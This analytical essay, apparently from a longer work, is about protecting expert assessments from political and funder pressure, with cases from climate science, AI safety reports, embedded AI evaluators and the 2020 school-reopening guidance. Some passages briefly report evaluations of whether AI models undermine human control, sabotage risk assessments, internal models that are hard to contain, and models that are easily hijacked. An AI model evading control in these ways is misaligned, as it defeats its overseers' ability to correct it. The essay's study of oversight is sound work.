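In July 2025 the US Energy Department published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen five well-known critics of mainstream climate assessments to write it: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but concluded that the warming seems to do less economic damage than commonly believed and that aggressive emission cuts could do more harm than good. The same day, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed withdrawing its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and cited the report in support.

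More than 85 scientists responded with a review of over 400 pages, which Dessler organized with the climate scientist Robert Kopp. They found selective citation and errors throughout, and judged the report unfit for making policy. Hausfather complained that the five authors had used a chart of carbon dioxide levels from the supplement to his 2019 paper to cast doubt on projections, without mentioning that the paper found the models had performed well. In September the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was "beyond scientific dispute."

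Some of the report's criticisms were sound. RCP8.5 is a poor default, and some recent models project too much warming. But the IPCC had published both points four years earlier, and neither supports the report's broader conclusions. The five authors shared an outlook, which spared them the pressure to compromise but meant that nobody with a different outlook could challenge a citation before publication. Dessler and Kopp's reviewers were also volunteers with a shared purpose, so their number adds little to their case. Checking their specific objections against the cited papers is a better test, and anyone can do it.

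### What "likely" means

Even a well-balanced committee can mislead readers through its choice of words. The IPCC tries to prevent this by giving its terms fixed meanings:

| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% to 100% |
| Very likely | 90% to 100% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0% to 1% |

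A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes how good the evidence is and how much experts agree about it. Readers can easily confuse this scale with the one for probability. In 2007 the IPCC judged it "more likely than not" that people had contributed to an increase in intense tropical storms, and a later special report gave that link "low confidence." A reader might think the probability had fallen, but "low confidence" describes the evidence and gives no probability.

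In a 2014 study of 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues asked people what probability the IPCC meant by the likelihood terms in sentences from its reports. Most answers were too close to 50%. People took "very likely" to mean well below 90% and "very unlikely" to mean well above 10%. Printing the numbers beside the words brought answers closer to the intended meaning in every sample. An earlier American study by the same group found that interpretations also varied with people's political ideology and views on climate change. Partisans can therefore read the same words differently without noticing, so a report on AI risk should always print the number.

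The IPCC's terms are also too coarse for catastrophes. Risks of 9% and one in a million are both "very unlikely," though the first would justify far more expensive precautions. A "likely range" causes a similar problem, because it may leave a one-in-three chance that the true value falls outside it. For sea level, the danger lies above the range, so a planner who misreads the top of the range as a maximum will overlook it.

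### How two AI reports handle disagreement

Two international bodies now write similar assessments of AI. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, which appeared in February. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly appoints its 40 members for three-year terms. They first met in March and finished the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) about three months later.

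The AI Safety Report and the UN panel both give governments less control over the text than the IPCC does. National delegates approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, so a single country can hold up a sentence. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers to the AI Safety Report, but these advisers gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. The UN panel had the same discretion, and its members promise not to take instructions from any government. But governments can more easily ignore a text they never approved. The United States commented on drafts of the 2026 AI Safety Report but declined to endorse it.

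Under the AI Safety Report's rules, which the UK government summarized in a notice titled *International AI Safety Report* (2024), writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree. They should also work toward consensus, but may note any dissent that remains. The 2024 interim edition set out opposing views on the likelihood of extreme risks, as Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* described. The advisers for 2026 also disagree widely. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could wipe out humanity; Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of such predictions; and Thomas Dietterich, who refused to answer the AI Impacts survey because of how its questions were framed.

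The executive summary of the 2026 edition is less informative about likelihoods. Bengio and colleagues write that it is "plausible" that AI progress will slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030. All three could be plausible whether acceleration had a 5% or a 60% chance, and a government would prepare very differently for each. The writers added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, to the main text. They could have put those numbers in the summary, which is what most officials read. On loss of control, the summary states that current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas. It gives no probability and doesn't describe who disagrees. The summary relied on evidence published before December 2025, so that judgment is now a year old.

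The UN panel handled economics best. Its report includes both an estimate that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years and a scenario in which output rises tenfold and wages collapse. It also explains why experts differ. In one large survey, they disagreed mostly about how the economy would respond to a given level of AI progress, and little about how fast AI would progress. The panel also reports a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, alongside Danish data showing almost no effect. A committee looking only for common ground might have left out both findings and written that the effect on jobs was uncertain.

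The panel gave less detail about catastrophe. It warns in its executive summary that the gap between AI's capabilities and our methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes," but gives no probability. The report also has a disclaimer that the text represents a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. This makes it easier for people who disagree to sign the same report, but readers can't tell which sentences the members disputed. The panel could hold an anonymous vote on each main finding and print the count.

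Its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, which is hard to do. The report mentions that a Global Fund on AI proposed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres "may help" countries pool resources. At the launch, Guterres told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). He is free to draw his own conclusion, but readers who dislike it may now distrust the evidence too. A different speaker, or a gap of a few weeks, would have separated the findings more clearly from the advice.

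The two reports are also less independent than they look. Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf advised the first and sit on the second, and the United Nations report cites the AI Safety Report as evidence on several points. Agreement between them is therefore only slightly more persuasive than one report reaching the same conclusion alone.

### Combining ten estimates

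Suppose an expert body does ask for probabilities. Eight of its ten members put the chance of some AI disaster at 2%, and two put it at 40%. The median is 2%, because the two middle estimates are both 2%. The mean is (8 × 2% + 2 × 40%) / 10, or 9.6%.

A third method averages the log odds. A probability of 2% means odds of 1 to 49, and the natural logarithm of 1/49 is −3.89. A probability of 40% means odds of 2 to 3, with a logarithm of −0.41. The average of the ten logarithms is −3.19, which converts back to odds of about 0.041, or a probability of 3.9%.

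The mean is correct if one group understands the problem and the other doesn't, and each expert is equally likely to be in the right group, because there is then a 20% chance that the true figure is 40% and an 80% chance that it is 2%. Averaging log odds has done well in forecasting tournaments, where experts often hold different pieces of the evidence, but the tournament questions were mostly about ordinary political events. The median is a good choice if some answers may be careless or dishonest, though it stays the same however worried the minority is.

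The methods also differ in how easily someone can manipulate them:

| Method | Original answers | The two worried experts say 80% | One of the eight says one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Mean | 9.6% | 17.6% | 9.4% |
| Average of log odds | 3.9% | 5.5% | 1.5% |

As in the anonymous surveys, a very high answer can inflate the mean. The log-odds figure is more sensitive to tiny answers, and a single answer of zero would make it impossible to calculate. The organizers can limit this by setting a minimum and maximum answer, such as 0.01% and 99.99%, but they have to set them before anyone responds.

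They should fix the method of combining the answers at the same time. Suppose a law requires extra safety tests whenever the panel's estimate exceeds 5%. With the original answers, the mean triggers the tests, but the median and the log-odds average don't. If the organizers chose the method after seeing the answers, they would in effect be deciding whether the tests happen, and they could make a respectable argument for any of the three. Opponents of the law would suspect them of picking the method for its result even if they had chosen honestly.

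No combined figure can replace the full set of answers. In the IPCC's vocabulary, 2%, 3.9% and 9.6% are all "very unlikely," while the two worried experts' estimate of 40% is "about as likely as not." A reader who saw only the combined estimate would not know that anyone held that view, and so would not know to ask for the reasons behind it. With ten experts, the organizers can print every estimate without names and summarize each side's reasoning. The main finding could read: "Eight of our ten members put the probability at 2%, and two put it at 40%. The method we registered in advance gives 4%."

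## Protecting assessments from governments, funders and employers

A committee can fix all its methods in advance and still depend on a government for its budget or on an AI company for its data. Even if neither demands a particular answer, experts who could lose a grant, a job or access to a model can guess which answers would put these at risk and avoid giving them. This is hard to measure because outsiders rarely see it happen. In early 2025, however, a change in American policy put much more pressure on some economists than on others, so researchers could compare the two groups.

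### A list of flagged words

In January 2025 President Trump signed executive orders against diversity programs and "gender ideology," and the government began screening research grants. The next month, news organizations reported that agencies such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) were using lists of flagged words, including "diversity," "women" and "climate crisis." Researchers did not automatically lose a grant for using a listed word. But by January 2026 the government had reportedly canceled or suspended 1,996 NSF grants.

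*Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) tested whether economists changed what they wrote. Economists often post working papers before a journal reviews them, so a paper's date is close to the time of writing. The researchers collected 28,081 working papers from January 2020 to June 2026 and classified 15,022 as American and 2,943 as British. They split the American papers by how much the authors' universities relied on federal research money. A paper counted as highly exposed if at least half its authors worked at universities with above-median reliance.

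Many of the flagged words also have politically neutral meanings in economics, where "equity" can mean a share in a company. A language model therefore classified each use by its context. A paper counted only if its abstract used a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment.

Until 2025 the two American groups followed similar trends. Then the share of such papers fell at the more exposed universities and, if anything, rose at the others. Comparing the averages before and after gives a relative fall of 2.5 percentage points (p = 0.052, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 5% of the time). A simpler pooled comparison gives 2.7 points (p = 0.025), though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 5 points. Since about 11% of papers overall used a flagged word in this way, the fall is roughly a quarter of the usual rate. Relative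 to British papers, the share fell by 3 points at the more exposed American universities (p = 0.068) and did not change at the less exposed ones.

Rohner and colleagues conclude that self-censorship explains the fall better than canceled grants do. Fewer than one in five American papers acknowledged any federal funding, and the effect remained when the researchers excluded those papers. The fall was larger where federal money made up a larger share of a university's research budget, but the dollar amount did not explain it. Economists also did not cut back further after their own universities announced hiring freezes or layoffs. Rohner and colleagues acknowledge that some economists may have been responding to what they thought their university's administrators wanted, which would make the employer a source of pressure too.

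It is less clear whether economists stopped studying certain subjects or only stopped using certain words. About half of the decline came from papers mainly about gender, race or the environment, but that half was not statistically significant on its own. The more exposed economists seem to have kept studying the environment while avoiding the listed words.

The result has other weak points. When the researchers classified economists by their own university instead of by the makeup of each paper's team, the fall shrank to 1.2 points and was no longer significant. A plain count of abstracts with any flagged word, whatever its context, showed no change, so the finding depends on the language model's classifications. The method detects only changes between groups, so it can't show whether economists were already censoring themselves before 2025, or in which political direction. It also measures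 vocabulary and subjects, so it doesn't show that anyone slanted a result.

Senior economists reacted about as much as junior ones, which suggests that a secure job is not enough protection. Researchers could use the same design for AI by comparing how often papers from groups that rely on federal money and groups that don't discuss loss of control, before and after September 2026.

### The renamed institute

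Scientists who worked with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also received a revised partner agreement in early 2025. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, a reprint of a WIRED report, the agreement no longer listed "AI safety," "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected, and it asked partners to prioritize "reducing ideological bias." It also dropped work on tracing where content comes from and on labeling AI-generated material. Removing the terms from the list of skills didn't forbid partners to use them, but the economists had not been forbidden to use the flagged words in their papers either.

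In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk quotes him complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." The center stayed within NIST and kept testing AI systems. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, its job includes finding vulnerabilities and threats in American and foreign systems. A government taskforce that tests models for national security risks was also still expanding as of May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

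That month NIST also removed "safety" from the name of its research consortium, a change FedScoop described as part of a continuing trend. But the consortium's six working groups include one on risks and impacts, one on bias in generative AI, and one on chemical and biological security. NIST expects much of the earlier work to continue.

The institute's vocabulary and some of its subjects changed, but these documents show no sign that it withdrew or revised a finding about risk. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart had published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In the fall of 2025, the renamed center reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models were much easier than American ones to hijack or to trick into obeying malicious requests. The center was still publishing warnings, but this one suited an administration competing with China. Because the reports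 cover different models, they can't show whether the center would now describe the same result more mildly. Publishing a finding about a leading American model that was unwelcome to the administration would be better evidence of the center's independence.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the government explicitly ended the institute's work on bias and disinformation. That is a loss, but because the government announced it, readers know not to take the institute's silence on those subjects as reassurance.

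### What outside evaluators may publish

AI companies can put pressure on evaluators by controlling access to their models and internal records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

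Even narrow categories of redaction can cover a lot of evidence. The estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

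A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full version of the November report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work." The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy was no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and asked for one by December 11.

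METR's access had already exposed a difference between what Anthropic wrote publicly and privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but left out this uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

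OpenAI announced its own arrangements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organizations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) will each investigate an agreed subject and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program but pointed out that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

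Apollo had six people and four months to study whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it said its right to publicly explain the limits of its work was an essential part of the agreement. That right soon proved useful when Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the project, perhaps too far for a definitive finding, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4. Without that warning, readers might take an inconclusive report to mean that Apollo had looked everywhere and found nothing.

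### Private doubts inside the companies

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

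"Many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the staff, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But they risk their jobs by talking, which makes their concern more credible. Someone who accepts David Sacks's charge that the labs use fear to win regulation will suspect the leaks too. The article is good evidence that some employees at both companies have serious doubts, but not of how common those doubts are or what probabilities the employees have in mind.

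Embedded evaluators could anonymously survey every technical employee at an AI company, asking for the probability that releasing the company's strongest internal model within six months would contribute to a specified kind of disaster. METR's team can already talk to Anthropic's staff, and OpenAI's rules provide for discussions with employees. The survey would need careful design. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey about how people used the models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

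### Terms to ask for

Researchers have the most bargaining power before they sign a contract or join a panel. They could ask for terms like these:

| Protection | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Publication | The evaluator may publish its conclusions. The company has 30 days to check facts and propose redactions, and cannot extend that period alone. |
| Logged redactions | The report marks each redaction, names its category and states whether a conclusion depends on it. |
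| Dissent | Any member of the team may add a statement, with or without a name, to every version of the report. |
| Mixed funding | No funder provides more than a quarter of the evaluator's budget. |
| Disclosure | Members list employers, shares, grants, political donations, campaign work, government posts and close personal ties from the past five years. |

A funder can delay unwelcome findings if the contract doesn't give the researcher a right to publish. A drug company paid the pharmacist Betty Dong to compare its thyroid drug with cheaper versions, under a contract that required its consent to publish. She found the drugs equivalent, the company objected, and the study appeared only in 1997, about two years late. An evaluator who insists on a right to publish may get less access, or none, but METR's experience in November shows that a company can grant the right and accept public disagreement.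 Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A fixed term, with a public notice if either side ends the contract early, would partly address this objection.

METR has also tried logging redactions. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) footnoted five redactions and judged them by criteria that included their scope and the company's reasons. Keeping a log takes staff time, and a detailed entry can reveal what the redaction was meant to hide, which is why METR found some of the November redactions hard to describe. Logging could also encourage people to keep sensitive discussions out of the documents, much as the virologists considered staying off email.

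American intelligence agencies have long recorded dissents. In a secret 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons, the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the majority view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, and inspectors later found no such program. The public version did not name the dissenting agencies and omitted one dissent, so the wording above covers every version. Dissents make a report longer, and opponents will quote them out of context. According to Brinsa, METR presented its finding of doubled speed as the judgment of "most" of the staff involved. Readers can see from this that the team was not unanimous, and dissenters could use a recorded dissent to explain why.

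The source of funding can matter even when nobody breaks a rule. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices and found that those paid for by the manufacturer reached favorable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. The review did not test whether having several funders is better than having one. The flagged-words study gives some indirect support for limiting any one funder's share, since the federal share of a university's budget predicted the economists' response but the dollar amount did not.

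Mixed funding takes time to raise and usually brings in less money. According to METR, it is funded by donations from many sources and takes no money from AI companies or their employees, though it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies. By comparison, Anthropic expects that it and the consulting firm Accenture will each invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Having many donors also doesn't guarantee a range of opinion. Several of METR's supporters, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, give heavily to work on extinction risk, so an evaluator that depends on them might fear publishing a reassuring result.

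Disclosure is easy but can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose that incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure also gives critics material. Gyges' case against METR relies partly on METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees.

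When authors disclose their politics, readers may also dismiss a finding because of its author's party, and an employer or official may punish the author for it. Members of a large panel could give the details to an independent administrator, who would publish only totals, such as how many had donated to each party. On a panel of five, even totals might identify someone, so the members would have to either disclose their politics openly or let the administrator exclude anyone with a serious conflict.

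## When a politician adopts the claim: the pediatricians and school reopening

Contract terms can protect experts from the people who pay them, but not from a politician who likes their finding and starts quoting it. In the summer of 2020, the American Academy of Pediatrics, a professional body with 67,000 members, published guidance on reopening schools. President Trump used it to demand that all schools open, and within days the academy issued a more cautious statement with the teachers' unions. The journalist David Zweig calls this an "about-face" and links it to Trump's endorsement, but the texts and dates support only part of that account.

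### From the guidance to the joint statement

The American Academy of Pediatrics published *COVID-19 Planning Considerations* on June 25, 2020. Its most quoted line was that all plans for the coming year "should start with a goal of having students physically present in school." The academy argued that long absences made it harder for schools to notice abuse, depression and suicidal thoughts, and that children seemed less likely to become severely ill and might be less likely to spread the virus. It also questioned the federal advice to space desks six feet apart where feasible, since many schools could do that only by keeping some students at home. It said three feet might work nearly as well, especially with masks. But the academy wanted every plan to change with the level of infection in the school and the community.

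Reopening was not yet strongly associated with either party. In *Nation's Pediatricians*, published in Education Week on June 29, Sparks (2020) summarized the guidance as a judgment that the harm of isolation was overtaking the health risk of opening schools, and did not mention Trump in the opening paragraphs. By July 7, according to Vice President Mike Pence, 47 governors had announced plans to reopen. Joe Biden, Trump's opponent in that year's election, also favored reopening if schools got enough money and flexibility, as his wife told a teachers' union that week.

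On July 6 Trump tweeted, in capital letters, that schools must open in the fall. At an event on the subject the next day, he suggested that some people were keeping schools closed for political gain and promised "a lot of pressure" on governors, according to the White House transcript. A White House fact sheet issued that day, *President Donald J. Trump Is Supporting the Safe Reopening of America's Schools*, quoted the academy's line about students being physically present but left out the condition about local infections.

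Sally Goza, the academy's president, spoke at the event. She repeated the goal but added that schools had to reopen safely, adapt to local infection levels and receive more money. The White House (2020) quoted her words "if at all possible" in an email that day. Florida had just ordered its schools to open five days a week. Goza told NPR on July 8 that a statewide mandate that ignored community spread "really goes against our recommendations" (WYSU, *Top Pediatrician Says States Shouldn't Force Schools To Reopen*, 2020).

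Meanwhile, the administration was threatening school budgets. In *Pediatricians and Education Groups*, Blad (2020) reports that Pence raised the possibility of tying future relief money to reopening, although Trump had no clear authority to cut off existing funds. On the morning of July 10, Trump asked on Twitter why the government should fund schools that stayed closed. The same day, the American Academy of Pediatrics (2020) published its joint statement with the two national teachers' unions and the school superintendents' association.

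### Comparing the texts

| | June 25 guidance | July 10 joint statement | August revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-person school | The goal from which all planning should start | A shared goal, if it is safe for students and staff | The June sentence, unchanged, then a warning that many places cannot do it safely |
| Local infections | Plans must adapt to them | Schools in badly affected areas should not have to open against local experts' judgment | "Uncontrolled spread" in many parts of the country |
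| Children and the virus | May be less likely to catch and spread it | Not discussed | Under 10, may be less likely to spread it; over 10, may spread it as efficiently as adults |
| Federal money | No request | "Substantial new investments," and no penalty for staying closed | More aid, whether schools teach in person or online |

The guidance did not change in July. A copy printed from the American Academy of Pediatrics website on August 10 gives June 25 as the last update and still contains the passage about three feet. Zweig writes that the academy dropped its opposition to the six-foot rule on July 10, but the joint statement doesn't mention distance.

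The July statement did change the emphasis, keeping the goal but leaving out much of the evidence for it. It described the benefits of attending school, such as meals and mental health support, but no longer listed abuse, depression and suicidal thoughts among the dangers of staying home. It also omitted the evidence that children might be less likely to spread the virus, which Goza had presented at the White House three days earlier. A one-page statement has to leave out most of a long document, but a reader who saw only the July text would have learned why reopening might be dangerous and very little about why pediatricians had thought it worth the risk.

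The American Academy of Pediatrics made its real revision later in August. It kept the June sentence word for word, but added that widespread infection would prevent safe in-person teaching in many districts, though in-person learning should remain the goal even there. It also became more cautious about older children, probably because of a large South Korean study that had made headlines in July. According to ProPublica's *The Students Left Behind by Remote Learning*, researchers had quickly pointed out that the study included very few infected children, and by mid-August further data from South Korea were casting doubt on its conclusion. So the academy had new evidence for its revision, but some of it was weak.

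### Four explanations for the July statement

Rising infections explain the August revision better than they explain the July statement. PBS's *How should schools reopen?* (2020) noted on July 2 that the guidance was already attracting attention as new cases reached record levels. Goza had promoted it on television on June 29 despite the surge, according to Fox News' *Dr. Goza*. The surge continued into July, and several states delayed the start of school. Asked about the two texts on July 17 in PBS's *How to Keep Kids Healthy as the Country Reopens* (2020), Sean O'Leary, vice chair of the academy's infectious disease committee, said that opening might not be safe where the virus was circulating widely, as it was in several Southern states. That answer is consistent with the June guidance, which would have led to different recommendations in June and July if local infections had risen. But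 it doesn't explain why the academy stopped presenting its evidence about children within three days.

The threat to withhold funds explains very well why the academy opposed that penalty in the statement. Nobody had proposed it in June, so the academy had no reason to oppose it then. The threat also gave the academy a common cause with the unions and superintendents, whose schools would have lost the money.

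Another explanation is that the academy was correcting a misreading. Chalkbeat's *Pediatricians distance themselves from Trump's school reopening push in new statement* (2020) argues that there had always been "significant daylight" between the academy and Trump, and the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *School Reopening Debate Highlights Student Health Concerns* calls his use of the guidance inaccurate. The dates support this explanation, because Goza stated the condition about local infections on July 7, before the joint statement. But the White House had quoted the academy accurately. It mistakenly treated a conditional goal as an order, and the academy had made that mistake easier by putting the conditions in a different part of the document from the goal.

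The evidence that the academy's members pressured it is thin. NPR's *Nation's pediatricians walk back support for in-person school* (2020) reports that the June guidance drew criticism for saying little about the safety of school staff, but doesn't attribute that criticism to pediatricians. Daily Nurse's *COVID Surge Fires Debate Over School Reopening Plans* found infectious disease specialists and family physicians more wary of reopening than some pediatricians were. Zweig heard from doctors who were afraid to question school closures, much as some scientists feared being associated with Trump over the lab leak. One pediatrician told him the subject was a "total third rail" at work, and others said superiors had reprimanded them. These accounts suggest self-censorship in the profession, but they come from unnamed people who contacted a journalist known for opposing closures, and they don't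 show that the academy's leaders gave in to similar pressure.

The misreading and the funding threat explain most of the joint statement. They don't explain the missing evidence, or why the academy corrected the president alongside unions with a direct interest in the outcome. Outsiders would need the drafts and related messages to know whether politics affected those choices. Nobody has published them, although Congress published the virologists' drafts and messages.

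Later editions returned to the original emphasis. The American Academy of Pediatrics reaffirmed the goal of in-person school in an update midway through the school year, citing new evidence that opening schools did not significantly increase community transmission. O'Leary has since conceded that "we probably kept schools closed longer than we should have," according to The Hospitalist. His remark judges the closures in hindsight and doesn't show whether the July statement was reasonable when the academy wrote it.

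### Why an honest adviser may avoid a true statement

Even a brave, nonpartisan expert may retreat from a claim that a politician has adopted. In *Political Correctness* (2001), the economist Stephen Morris imagines a social scientist who has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. She isn't racist, but racists would oppose affirmative action too, so a policymaker who hears her conclusion will be more likely to suspect that she is, and will discount her advice on other subjects. If she cares enough about those subjects, she may keep her influence by recommending a policy she thinks is mistaken.

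Morris models this as a game with two rounds. In each, one of two equally likely states of the world is true, and an adviser receives a signal that is usually right. A "good" adviser wants the same thing as the decision maker, while a "bad" one always pushes in the same direction. The decision maker hears the advice, acts, learns the truth and revises his opinion of the adviser before they face a new question in the second round.

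Suppose that 20% of advisers on AI risk are partisans who always say "low risk," and that the risk is truly low half the time. Honest advisers report what they find, so they say "low" half the time. When a legislator hears "low," the probability that the adviser is a partisan is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. An honest adviser who says "low" therefore raises the legislator's suspicion of partisanship from 20% to 33%. Saying "high" would lower it to zero, because partisans never say that.

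Suppose honest advisers are right 90% of the time. If she says "low" and the risk turns out to be low, the legislator's suspicion that she is partisan falls to 22%, still slightly above where it began, because a partisan would also have been right. If the risk turns out to be high, the suspicion jumps to 71%. The truth of a forecast about an AI catastrophe may not emerge for decades, and until it does the suspicion will stay at 33%.

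The suspicion affects how much he trusts her next piece of advice. When she says that a second, unrelated risk is "low", he should put the probability that it is low at 70% if she also said "low" the first time, and at 90% if she said "high". She can therefore gain influence over the second decision by misleading him about the first risk.

Listeners can work this out, which makes the problem worse. If half the honest advisers who find a low risk say "high" anyway, half of the people who still say "low" are partisans. "High" also becomes less informative, because it now implies a 63% chance that the risk is high, down from 90%. Morris proves that when honest advisers care enough about their future influence, the advice conveys no information.

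He also finds benefits in advisers' concern for their reputations. It makes partisans less blatant and helps listeners identify them, so the overall effect can be good or bad depending on the model's parameters. The model contains no data on how often experts behave this way, and it assumes that listeners can't check the advice for themselves. An AI researcher who publishes her data and methods depends less on her reputation, though she may still decide that a sensitive result isn't worth publishing.

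After July 6, the pediatricians' call to open schools became suspect, at least to people who distrusted Trump. In AI, which estimates seem suspect depends on the audience. A legislator who worries about industry-funded researchers will distrust a low estimate of risk, while one who worries about activists will distrust a high one. A researcher who testifies before both can lose influence whatever she says, but she will be tempted to adjust her estimate to suit whichever one she expects to need again.

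### How far an endorsement should move an estimate

Many people treated Trump's endorsement as evidence about schools. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told ProPublica that her members had been ready to return if it was safe until Trump and his education secretary intervened. She had a reason to blame them, but a Baltimore teacher who wanted schools open also saw his colleagues react badly to the intervention. A Brookings Institution study cited by ProPublica found that districts' decisions correlated much more closely with support for Trump in 2016 than with local case numbers. Some or all of that correlation could come from other differences between Republican and Democratic areas, such as the strength of their unions, rather than from his endorsement.

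Suppose someone gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, and then a politician endorses it. The endorsement's likelihood ratio determines how far the estimate should move.

| Chance he endorses it if true | Chance he endorses it if false | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 30% |
| 90% | 60% | 39% |
| 60% | 90% | 22% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% |

A drop from 30% to 10% is justified only if the politician is about four times as likely to endorse the claim when it is false as when it is true. Hardly anyone is that reliably wrong, since avoiding the truth so consistently would require knowing it quite well. A politician who makes many careless claims is closer to the first row. He would endorse a useful claim whether or not it was true, so his endorsement is no evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 30%.

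The same reasoning applies to praise from a politician one admires. Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence is evidence of danger only to the extent that he would have been less likely to propose it if the danger were small. Trump's assurance that the feared events "won't happen" should be judged the same way. An endorsement that could hurt a politician can be more informative. Mike Rogers risked a disagreement with Trump when he called for slower AI development, so he was less likely than most to do it without being persuaded. But he was also running for office when most voters thought AI was moving too fast, which weakens the inference.

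An endorsement can also change the risk itself. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of a serious AI accident at 4% if Congress requires safety tests and 8% if it doesn't, and thinks Congress is equally likely to do either. Her overall estimate is 6%. If a president's opposition cuts the chance of the law to 25%, her estimate should rise to 7%. It rises only because the law is less likely, not because she has learned anything about how AI systems behave, so she should also publish the 4% and 8% and explain that neither has changed.

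### What to do when a party cites your finding

A researcher can prepare for this before publication by putting the main condition in the sentence people are most likely to quote. The American Academy of Pediatrics eventually did this in its *COVID-19 Guidance for Safe Schools* (2021), where the goal had become keeping students "safe and physically present in school." A politician could no longer quote the goal without mentioning safety.

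Once a politician has cited the finding, the researcher can follow four steps:

1. Restate the finding and its uncertainty, in the original wording where possible.
2. Correct any misuse by quoting the politician's sentence and explaining which part the finding supports. Put policy advice and requests for money in a separate document.
3. Leave the estimate alone unless the evidence has changed. If it has, explain that change separately.
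4. Put the other party's name on the politician's sentence, and ask whether you would issue the same correction, just as quickly and prominently, with the same co-signers.

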